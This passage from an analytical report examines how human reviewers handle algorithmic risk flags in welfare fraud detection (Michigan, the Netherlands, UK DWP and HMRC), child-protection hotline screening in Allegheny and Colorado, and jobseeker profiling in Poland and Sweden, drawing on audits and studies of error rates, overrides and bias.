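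The state later reviewed its fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an error rate of 93 per cent among the first automated cases reviewed, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gave the count as 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. For cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim figure of 6,872 reversals out of 14,454, or 47.5 per cent. After the full review, *IEEE Spectrum* reported error rates of 85 per cent for 40,195 automated findings and 44 per cent for 22,589 findings with staff involvement.

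Findings that involved staff were therefore wrong far less often, although nearly half were still wrong. About 15 automated findings were right for every 85 that were wrong, compared with about 56 for every 44 when staff were involved. If both groups had started with equally good flags, staff would have multiplied the odds of a correct finding by about seven, compared with three for the hypothetical worker in the earlier calculations.

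But the flags handled by staff may have differed in quality from the others. Michigan did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have handled cases with more evidence or cases where the claimant had replied. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks. The review also covered only fraud findings, so it can't show how many false flags staff had dismissed or how many real frauds they had missed. The agency was also checking its own work, so a reversal may sometimes mean only that the evidence was too weak.

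In 72 per cent of the interim reversals, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. Suppose someone earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefit for the rest. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages become $200 a week, and the claimant appears to have hidden earnings while on benefit. Staff who compared the averaged figure with the claim would find a mismatch every time. Only the employer's week-by-week records, which staff were missing, could clear the claimant. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income.

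Honest claimants could also create a mismatch themselves. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned in each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Her case lasted a year and a half, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the end.

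Michigan has left fraud findings to trained staff since August 2015, a change it confirmed in a court agreement in 2017. The volume of cases remained a problem. A state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, and in nearly 80 per cent of them the agency had not made the payments. Unlike in a supermarket, a false alert that nobody answers in a benefit office can do harm, because it can leave an honest claimant without money.

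### How a Dutch flag became a presumption

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, began using a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials manually reviewed the riskiest applications, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they got no information about what had produced the high scores.

One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who knew that nationality affected the score could at least have allowed for it. To a reviewer who didn't know, a high score looked like a sign that something in the file was wrong and that they had to find it.

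Parents had to document their childcare costs, and the authority could demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. These demands could reach tens of thousands of euros. Reviewers who search a file closely under rules like these will often find a fault, whether or not the family has cheated, and each fault seems to confirm that the model was right to flag the file.

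The authority also kept a separate list of about 270,000 people with possible signs of fraud, often without investigating whether the suspicion was justified. It refused some parents a payment plan because it had labelled them deliberately or grossly negligent. When parents asked for their files to find out what they had done wrong, some received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. Many of the worst-treated families were suspected because they used a particular childminding agency, and staff stopped payments to its customers as a group. The strict repayment rule would have ruined families no matter how the authority had selected them, and the highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

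### Hiding the flag from the reviewer

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also keeps reviewers from seeing why a model selected a case, but it does so to protect claimants. Dutch officials knew that a case was high-risk but not why, whereas DWP tries to keep its staff from knowing either.

Since May 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The riskiest requests go to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that the caseworker does not see the risk score or learn that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk. This makes it harder for caseworkers to assume that every case is suspicious, and it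 lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides the risk score from caseworkers. How well this works depends on how many low-risk cases they see, which DWP does not say. If only one case in 50 is low-risk, a caseworker can still reasonably suspect all of them. DWP also has not published a comparison with caseworkers who can see the score, so nobody outside the department can tell how much hiding it changes decisions.

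In 2024–25, caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in requests the model rated high-risk as in a random sample. DWP does not publish the model's precision, but a rough guess is possible. The department estimates that fraud and error cost at most £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances, or 7.5 per cent. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, about 22 per cent of the model's referrals would be correct. The real figure could be quite different, because the estimate measures money rather than requests and leaves out the fraud that DWP stopped.

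Flags usually delay honest applicants only briefly. When caseworkers approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day. But applicants may also have to find extra evidence, and this burden falls unevenly. The model clearly flagged too many people aged 55 to 65. They were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct.

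The result for foreign nationals is harder to judge. They were 2.27 times as likely as British nationals to be referred, and their referrals were about equally likely to be correct. DWP treats this as an inconsistency that needs attention. It would be acceptable under one common definition of fairness, which requires flags to be equally likely to be correct for both groups. But an honest foreign applicant was much more likely to face a review than an honest British one. IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, visited DWP and was assured that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The model could still produce the gap by using other information that differs between the groups.

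In all of these figures, a referral counts as correct if the caseworker refused to pay. If caseworkers are harder on some applicants, or if some honest people can't produce the evidence, the model will look more accurate than it is. DWP also retrains the model on these decisions, so the model may learn the caseworkers' mistakes. Hiding the score from caseworkers therefore protects the current applicant and also stops the model from influencing the decisions that DWP later uses to judge and retrain it. But caseworkers still see the rest of the application, so hiding the score cannot remove any bias they bring to it.

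Outside auditors have been more critical of the model's value and of DWP's openness about it. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the model saved an estimated £4.4 million over three years, and that DWP could not state its cost. By comparison, the department overpaid about £6.7 billion in Universal Credit in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said such small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee found that only 11 of the 125 entries in the government's public register of algorithms mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics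 to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

DWP has also assigned thousands of staff and contractors to a slower process, the Targeted Case Review, in which an agent asks for evidence and interviews the claimant. Rules select most of the cases, and some are chosen at random to detect new kinds of error. The National Audit Office reports that an outside company reviewed nearly 155,000 cases between September 2024 and March 2025 for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. The company's agents must pass any decision about entitlement to DWP staff. With this much funding, agents can ask claimants for their side of the story, unlike an analyst who has less than a minute per purchase.

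### When nobody checked the payroll

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had a good check for false flags but dropped it. Parents who move abroad usually lose child benefit, but HMRC often doesn't know they have left. In 2024 it tried matching claims with Home Office travel records to find parents who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened next.

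Both departments knew that the records could not prove where someone lived, because they covered only flights and showed who had planned to travel rather than who had left. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records first and dropped anyone who was apparently still working in Britain. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 people and found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

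The experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people. It later found that 38 per cent were ineligible and 59 per cent were either eligible or still working in Britain. The remaining cases were undecided.

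The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that those affected included a mother who had not checked in for her flight because she was in hospital with sepsis. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that another woman lost her benefit after a five-day trip to New York. In Northern Ireland, people who flew out and came home by road through Ireland appeared never to have returned.

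HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension by hand and that it had not automated these decisions. But without the payroll check, staff had little evidence to weigh against the travel record. At the peak, HMRC opened more than 5,000 cases in a week.

The missing check explains only part of the fall in accuracy. HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, which cleared 5,327 people. If staff had removed them at the start, about 49 per cent of the remaining cases would have been ineligible, still well below the pilot's 61 per cent. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The accuracy figure also depends on what HMRC accepted as proof of eligibility. It later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which may have let some ineligible claimants through. But it normally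 ended payments to anyone who did not reply, so some of those counted as ineligible may have been eligible parents who gave up on the 73-question form.

HMRC still estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. When HMRC restarted the rollout in March 2026, it took on only 50 new cases a week at first, restored the payroll check and added ferry and rail journeys to the records. It also stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. Parents now have at least a month to reply, and HMRC suspends payments only if they don't, so a wrongly flagged parent who misses the letter can still lose money.

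## Child protection workers and risk scores

The people who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have plenty of evidence to weigh against the software's output, unlike HMRC's temporary staff. They hear from the caller, can open the family's records, and typically spend 30 to 60 minutes on each report. Since August 2016, the county has also given them a computer-generated risk score. In the early years, a software fault made some of these scores wrong without the workers knowing, and researchers later used the fault to measure how often workers followed the wrong scores.

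### From a phone call to an investigation

When someone calls the county's hotline, a screener records the allegation and enters the family's details in the case system. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges physical or sexual abuse. For most other reports, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, the county can choose whether to investigate. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports it received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

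The screener then clicks a button, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses more than 100 facts about each child and the adults in the report, taken from linked records of child protection, jail, juvenile probation, and mental-health and drug treatment. The first version ran two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if it didn't. The screener saw a single number, the highest that either model gave any child in the report.

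Screeners must generate the score before they finalise a decision, but they also consider the call and the records. If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Despite the label, a screener can still drop the report if a supervisor approves.

The county replaced the first version of the tool in late 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that the new version predicts only a child's removal from home, partly because a high chance of another call could simply reflect a custody dispute. About 24 per cent of reports now fall under a high-risk rule, which a supervisor can override only by giving a written reason. The screen recommends no investigation for another 4 per cent, which are low-scoring reports about older children. The county still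 uses the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.

### What the score leaves out

Unlike a police officer checking a face match, a hotline screener using the first Allegheny model had to answer a different question from the one the software was built to answer, because the model did not use the allegation that prompted the call. A screener who heard something alarming and investigated despite a low score was adding information the model lacked, which is how the county meant people to use the score.

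Similar tools in Colorado also leave out the current allegation. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial of one of these tools, gives two examples of when to depart from the score. A child with no history of contact with the agency may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

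The second Allegheny version does include the allegation as a set of data fields. Vaithianathan and colleagues say that leaving it out of the first version may have made the scores less believable to screeners, who had always relied on it heavily. The change makes it harder for screeners to know when to override a score. A screener who discounts a high score because the allegation sounds minor may be counting the allegation twice, since the score already reflects it. However, the caller's full account still contains details that no data field can hold.

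The score also predicts removal from home, not whether an investigation would help. A family that already has a social worker may be at high risk and still gain nothing from another visit. Even the highest scores leave a lot of doubt. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance.

### Scores built on missing records

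It is therefore hard to judge an override by the score alone. The Allegheny fault helps because researchers could work out what many of the scores should have been. The software sometimes returned a zero when a family had records to count, which left part of the family's history out of the calculation. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with those screeners had seen. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the model's correct output, which is only an estimate of the risk to the child.

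The original study covered 11,802 reports on which screeners had a choice. The extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used a different selection, with 12,680 reports from before the tool and 10,946 from after it, up to December 2017. It also adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation.

Screeners took notice of the tool. Before it existed, screeners in the extended study investigated 65 per cent of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 77 per cent of such reports, while the share for all other reports fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

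But the workers did not follow scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

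Screeners were less good at rejecting wrong labels. In the original study, they and their supervisors overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, so they still investigated 57 per cent of the families with a wrong label. By the earlier calculation, a check like this multiplies the odds that a label is correct by only about 1.2, compared with three for the imaginary worker reviewing face matches. These errors may matter less than the figures suggest, because a family wrongly scored 18 instead of 17 could well have needed an investigation anyway.

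The extended study compared wrongly labelled reports with similar reports that had no label. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the label, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. The researchers see this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. But the study had only 41 wrongly labelled reports, and the difference did not meet its own standard for statistical significance. The data can't show whether screeners believed the label or just didn't want to ask a supervisor for permission to ignore it.

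The finding about low scores rests on many more cases, but the fault did not affect families at random. Screeners were more likely to investigate a family with a wrongly low score than other families with the same true score, with odds about 1.7 times as high. If they had only been correcting for the errors, they would have treated the two groups alike. The fault probably affected riskier families more often, perhaps because a false zero lowers the score more when a family has a long record. When the county investigated these families, it was also more likely to offer them services or reopen an old case, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to worry. This is not an independent test, because the same agency decides who gets services, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families it left alone.

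### How workers corrected errors they did not know about

Screeners could make up for the fault without knowing about it because, unlike Michigan's fraud staff, they had a second source of information. The records missing from the calculation were still in the county's data system, where screeners could read them. A screener who had just read about a parent's earlier neglect case and listened to a worried teacher had reason to investigate, whether the score was 12 or 18.

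De-Arteaga and her colleagues think experience also helped. Many of the screeners had done the job before the tool arrived and knew how to read a raw file. People who join later and learn the work with a score in front of them may not develop the same skill, though the study could not test this.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have been lucky. If it had listed the facts behind each score, screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, and they would then have missed the same history the software missed. But an attentive screener might also have spotted a false zero in the list and reported the fault.

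Screeners may have handled false low scores better than false high ones because a caller's account can give a strong reason to investigate but can rarely prove that a child is safe. A screener can act on a single alarming detail despite a low score, but has to be confident that nothing is wrong before dismissing a high one. Snow's interviews with social workers fit this pattern.

### Black and white children

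Black families are more likely than white families to have the kinds of official records that raise a score. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues therefore asked in 2022 whether Allegheny's screeners passed on the tool's racial gap or reduced it. They compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk.

The county objected to the data that Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues had used and sent them new files. Within days, they published *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), which gave revised figures for the reports on which the county had a choice.

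| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held in the new data, since the original paper had also found a larger gap for the tool alone (20 points) than for the screeners (9 points). The accuracy result reversed, however. The first analysis had found the tool alone more accurate than the screeners (51.0 against 46.5 per cent), and the second found it less accurate (48.4 against 50.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better. They had also found in interviews that screeners were not trying to predict the same thing as the tool, so judging them on its target was like judging them at "a game they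 are not actually playing".

The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, which on its own would have investigated 58 per cent of the children, compared with roughly 47 per cent for the screeners. That difference may account for some of the extra gap. The extended version of the fault study avoids this problem by holding the overall rate constant. It finds that the tool alone would have investigated 66 per cent of reports involving a Black child and 51 per cent of others, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 points for screeners using the tool. The screeners' gap was also 9 points before the tool arrived, so they kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it.

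The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the tool has done better than that. Its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) cites three studies in which racial gaps shrank after a tool was introduced. Two used the county's own data. A Stanford evaluation the county commissioned found that the gap in investigations fell by 32 per cent, and a paper by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers found that it fell by 46 per cent. The third study was an early version of the Colorado trial.

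These findings are compatible with Cheng's main result, because they compare screeners before and after the tool was introduced, not screeners with the tool acting alone. But they conflict with the two analyses that found almost no change in the screeners' own gap. The Stanford team studied a later period, October 2019 to March 2021, when the county was using the tool's second version and had changed other policies, and the pandemic had disrupted reporting. It also adjusted for differences between the children. Any of these could explain the disagreement.

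A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved, since the children may face different levels of danger. Hospital records offer a partial check. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that a high-risk rating from the second version was associated with 1.89 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an injury among non-Black children, but 1.41 times among Black children. Because the rating is a weaker sign of injury for a Black child, a screener has some reason to treat it more cautiously.

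### When the number comes up in a meeting

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of workers' conversations to examine what they thought of the score, which statistics on decisions can't show. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams meet to go through new reports. The researchers obtained recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for an average of about 12 minutes per report. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after its first discussion and was supposed to take it into account before deciding.

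Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Another called middling scores useless. Their complaint is understandable, because they had to decide whether or not to investigate. But a child with a middling score was very likely to stay at home, since scores below 9 meant less than a 5 per cent chance of removal within two years and even a 20 meant only 35 per cent. The screen also showed these percentages, but the teams talked only about the score.

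The team questioned a score only when it disagreed with their own view, and then they looked for reasons it might be wrong. In one meeting a caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15, and decided to "stick with 8". Many of the team's reasons were good, even though this pattern looks like selective adherence. In a case of possible neglect with a score of 19, a caseworker pointed out facts that the model did not have: nothing in the report suggested the boy was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, and he had made it home from school.

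Some of their other reasons were mistaken. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the material.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, both times in favor of looking into the family. In one, the team had decided to drop an unclear report of physical abuse, but saw a score of 16 and reconsidered unexplained cuts on the child. In the other, a report of sexual abuse scored 20, and a caseworker who no longer felt comfortable leaving it alerted colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Across all the reports, there was no clear link between scores and decisions. The sample is small, the tool was new, and the teams knew researchers were recording them, so they may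 have tried harder than usual to show independent judgment.

### A score available only in the morning

The effect of a score may also wear off. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Vaithianathan had led the development of these tools.

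Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to send more of them to a less formal assessment, with little change for high-risk families. In their most detailed analysis, teams accepted a smaller share of low-risk reports, a drop of about nine percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even as teams looked at the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned all they could from the score or begun to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate after the pandemic.

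The study is less convincing than its morning-and-afternoon set-up suggests. The methods section describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool arrived, but Haim and Vaithianathan say in their discussion of limitations that unreliable time records made this impossible. The two sessions may simply have received different kinds of report. After the tool arrived, morning teams accepted 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was 11 in both. One would expect the opposite if the score mainly led teams to accept fewer reports.

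In a separate analysis in the same paper, which does not depend on the time of day, Haim and Vaithianathan used the fact that the screen coloured each score from green to red. They compared families just below and just above each change of colour, whose predicted risk was almost the same. Most changes made no clear difference, but teams were more likely to accept a report, and to choose a formal investigation, when a score was just high enough to turn from orange to red. Similarly, workers in the Douglas County transcripts reacted to the top of the scale and not to the middle.

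Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for managers. Scores may change very little if workers are free to ignore them, but enforcing them gives workers less room to use information the model lacks. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring cases by default and ask teams to explain any exception, much as Allegheny already does.

### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families to two groups so that the cases they compared would be similar. From November 2020 to March 2022, screening teams in a large Colorado county could see a risk score for families in only one group. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

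Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. A combined measure of visits that can point to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That is a small change for the average child, but equals about a ninth of the difference between children the county took into foster care and those it did not.

The result for the combined measure only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046, against the usual limit of 0.05). The researchers had chosen the types of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They also report a 60 per cent drop in the number of children with the most extreme hospital records, but they had not planned to test this, and it concerns fewer than 50 children. A second trial of this size would be very valuable.

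The teams got these results because their investigations shifted towards children who were in more danger of harm, judging by their later hospital records. They did not do this by obeying the score, since they investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that they talked more about who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. Most of the benefit came from complicated reports. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past, which left them more time to consider the new allegation.

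This is hard to reconcile with Douglas County, where teams almost never changed their minds after seeing a score. Timing may explain part of the difference. In the trial, a team member looked up the score after the group had heard the allegation but before they discussed it. The Douglas County teams had already formed a view when they saw the score, so it could only confirm or challenge their decision. Neither study varied the timing, and the two counties differed in other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

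Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the software decide alone for some of the children, so they estimated what would have happened if the software had made the decisions, and if teams had been forced to investigate above a certain score. By their estimates, the teams who could depart from the score probably did better than they would have under either approach.

Haim and Vaithianathan found the opposite in their county, where a policy based on the score would have outperformed the staff. But they judged performance by how well decisions predicted removal from home, the outcome the developers had trained the model to predict, while Grimon and Mills used hospital records. The choice of measure can make a good decision look like a mistake. If a worker sends an investigator to a low-scoring family and the visit leads to help that keeps the child safe at home, the investigation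 will count as needless when judged by removals, though it can count as a success when judged by hospital records.

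## Employment caseworkers who may override a profile

Public employment offices use software to profile jobseekers. The software combines a person's answers with official records and produces a category or a predicted chance of finding a job, which affects whether the office offers training, coaching or very little help. By 2019 about a third of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, used some form of profiling, according to Rambjer's *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025).

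Staff can usually override the profile, but how often they do varies widely. Polish counsellors changed fewer than 1 profile in 100, while Swedish caseworkers departed from the recommendation in about 1 case in 7. An earlier Swiss pilot gave a similar tool to randomly chosen caseworkers, but compliance was so poor that the trial found no significant effect on employment.

### Three profiles in Poland

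From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The government presented this as a more objective replacement for the judgment of local staff. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018) report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software answered eight of 24 questions from recorded data such as age, education and time out of work. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. Each answer carried points, which measured the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness".

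Profile I was for people with the best prospects, who were supposed to need less help. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. People in profile III, about a third of the total, could not use most programmes, and the special schemes meant for them hardly existed in practice. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

A counsellor could change the result by typing in a justification. According to ministry figures, counsellors did this in 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of them had done it at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so this rate equals one or two changes per counsellor.

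### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital-rights group, also criticised the system, arguing that criteria such as disability and place of residence led to discrimination. Despite their criticism, counsellors may have agreed with most of the system's results, especially since it had only three broad categories.

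The assigned profile could also suit the counsellor. One called profile III "a big plus" because she did not have to take care of the people in it and had more time for those she could help. Her office saw some people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. Local staff believed that most people in this group had registered only to get free health insurance.

Lack of time probably mattered too. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. A 2015 Panoptykon report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz describes a short-staffed office that profiled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each. The interviews filled the working day and left no time to write justifications.

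Counsellors also had reason to worry about who would read their justifications. The software showed a warning that every change of profile was recorded, and the ministry could inspect the changes. The official handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers, so an override based on suspicion was easier to defend than one based on sympathy.

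These pressures are hard to separate, because the same justification took time and exposed the counsellor to scrutiny. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. Her framework adds policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In Poland, a counsellor with no automation bias could still have had good reasons to leave a profile unchanged.

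### Changing the answers instead

A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could also choose different answers. The software then calculated a different profile, and the counsellor had nothing to justify. The 2022 study found that staff did work around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

The form left counsellors a lot of room for judgement. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. It had 22 possible answers, but none was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was the lack of an address. If the problem was personal hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the software calculated,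 which cut that person off from most help.

Other answers depended on conditions that the form could not record. A jobseeker might say they would commute three hours a day if the pay was high enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as readiness to commute. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer. Jobseekers could not correct them, because the ministry advised staff to hide the form and its answer choices.

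Much of this was ordinary interpretation. It became a hidden override only when the counsellor wanted a particular profile and picked answers to get it. To do that, the counsellor needed some idea of how the scoring worked, and the ministry refused to publish those details until a court ruled against it in 2016. Counsellors who profiled dozens of people a day could probably learn some of it by experience. The final form did not show which answers they had adjusted.

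Managers could also get around a profile's consequences without changing the profile. The law let offices give profile II services to people in profile I in exceptional cases. One manager spoke of having to "pick raisins" and told staff to use this exception for motivated clients, who were likely to find work and so improve the office's results and bonuses.

### What a low override rate can show

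Poland's override rate of 0.58 per cent means that nearly everyone kept the profile the software calculated from the recorded answers. It does not show whether those profiles were right, or even whether counsellors thought they were. The three invented offices below each profile 1,000 people and report the same override rate.

| Office | Profiles the counsellors think are wrong | Openly changed | Changed through the answers | Left alone | Reported override rate |
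|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors mostly agree with the software | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Counsellors adjust the answers | 50 | 6 | 44 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Counsellors give in | 50 | 6 | 0 | 44 | 0.6% |

The last office is the only one where the human check fails in the way that critics of a low override rate usually suspect. In the second office, counsellors act on every disagreement, but neither the people they serve nor the managers who monitor the system can see the disagreements. An agency could tell these offices apart by saving every edit to the answers, or by having a second counsellor independently interview some of the same people.

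Hidden overrides also distort any evaluation of the software. If counsellors adjust the answers used to produce a profile, evaluators credit or blame the algorithm for the counsellors' judgment.

Swedish records give some idea of how often a recommendation changes because a caseworker changes the answers behind it. Jobseekers in Sweden fill in their own details online, and a caseworker can later correct them and run the software again. At the first meeting, this changed the recommendation in 5 per cent of profilings, nearly nine times Poland's rate of open overrides. Many of these changes probably corrected mistakes or outdated details. But they would all count as agreement in a statistic that compared each decision only with the latest recommendation.

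### Random meetings in Sweden

Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. The software used 26 pieces of information to predict whether a person would find work within six months. Caseworkers saw only its recommendation, which was to let the person search alone, offer job search assistance such as coaching, or provide more intensive support such as training.

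Jobseekers booked meetings without knowing which caseworker they would see, and the service assigned caseworkers more or less at random. Caseworkers who often overrode the software therefore saw much the same kinds of people as those who rarely did, so differences in the jobseekers' later employment should mostly reflect the caseworkers' decisions.

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases, counting only the choice between searching for work alone and any kind of programme. They rejected 9 per cent of recommendations to search alone and 54 per cent of recommendations for a programme. Just below the score that separated the two recommendations, they rejected about 70 per cent of programme recommendations. The recommendation seems to have made no difference to the decision in these borderline cases.

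The rules for overriding varied with the recommendation. Caseworkers had to give a written reason for rejecting job search assistance, but they still sent about 40 per cent of the people recommended for it to look for work on their own. This requirement therefore can't fully explain Poland's very low rate. Moving someone into job search assistance against the recommendation required a committee's approval. This stricter rule had more effect, as Rambjer's data contain no such moves.

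### Two ways to judge the overrides

The Swedish service aims to help the people most likely to stay unemployed and to raise employment overall. These aims can conflict, because the people with the worst prospects are not always the ones a programme helps most. Like the child protection scores, the software predicts only risk, so even if its predictions were perfect, a skilled caseworker could in theory make better decisions by also judging who would benefit.

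Rambjer found that overrides made decisions worse by both standards. The people caseworkers left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than an equally large group chosen by the software, which suggests that caseworkers were worse at identifying who needed help. Nobody can observe how people in a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer estimated this partly from caseworkers who let nearly everyone search alone. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the software.

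The software was not very good. It classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, against 57 per cent for random guesses, and its assignments beat random assignment by only 1.8 points on Rambjer's measure. The margin would have been 2.8 points if the service had not changed the ranking by setting different cut-offs for people who had been unemployed longer. This policy harmed the targeting almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

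Overall employment fell too. Compared with never overriding, the average override rate was associated with a 1.4 percentage point drop in the share of jobseekers who found full-time work within six months, and with about 3 per cent lower earnings. Most of the drop came from which people caseworkers chose to send to programmes rather than how many they sent, though people in a programme may have less time to look for work. After 12 months, the effect on employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and some training may take longer than that to show benefits.

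### Private information or noise

Caseworkers may override a profile because they have information the software lacks, or because their judgments are inconsistent or biased. The reasons they gave for rejecting job search assistance offer some evidence. The table shows how often people then found full-time work, compared with the 55.6 per cent that Rambjer would expect if caseworkers had chosen at random.

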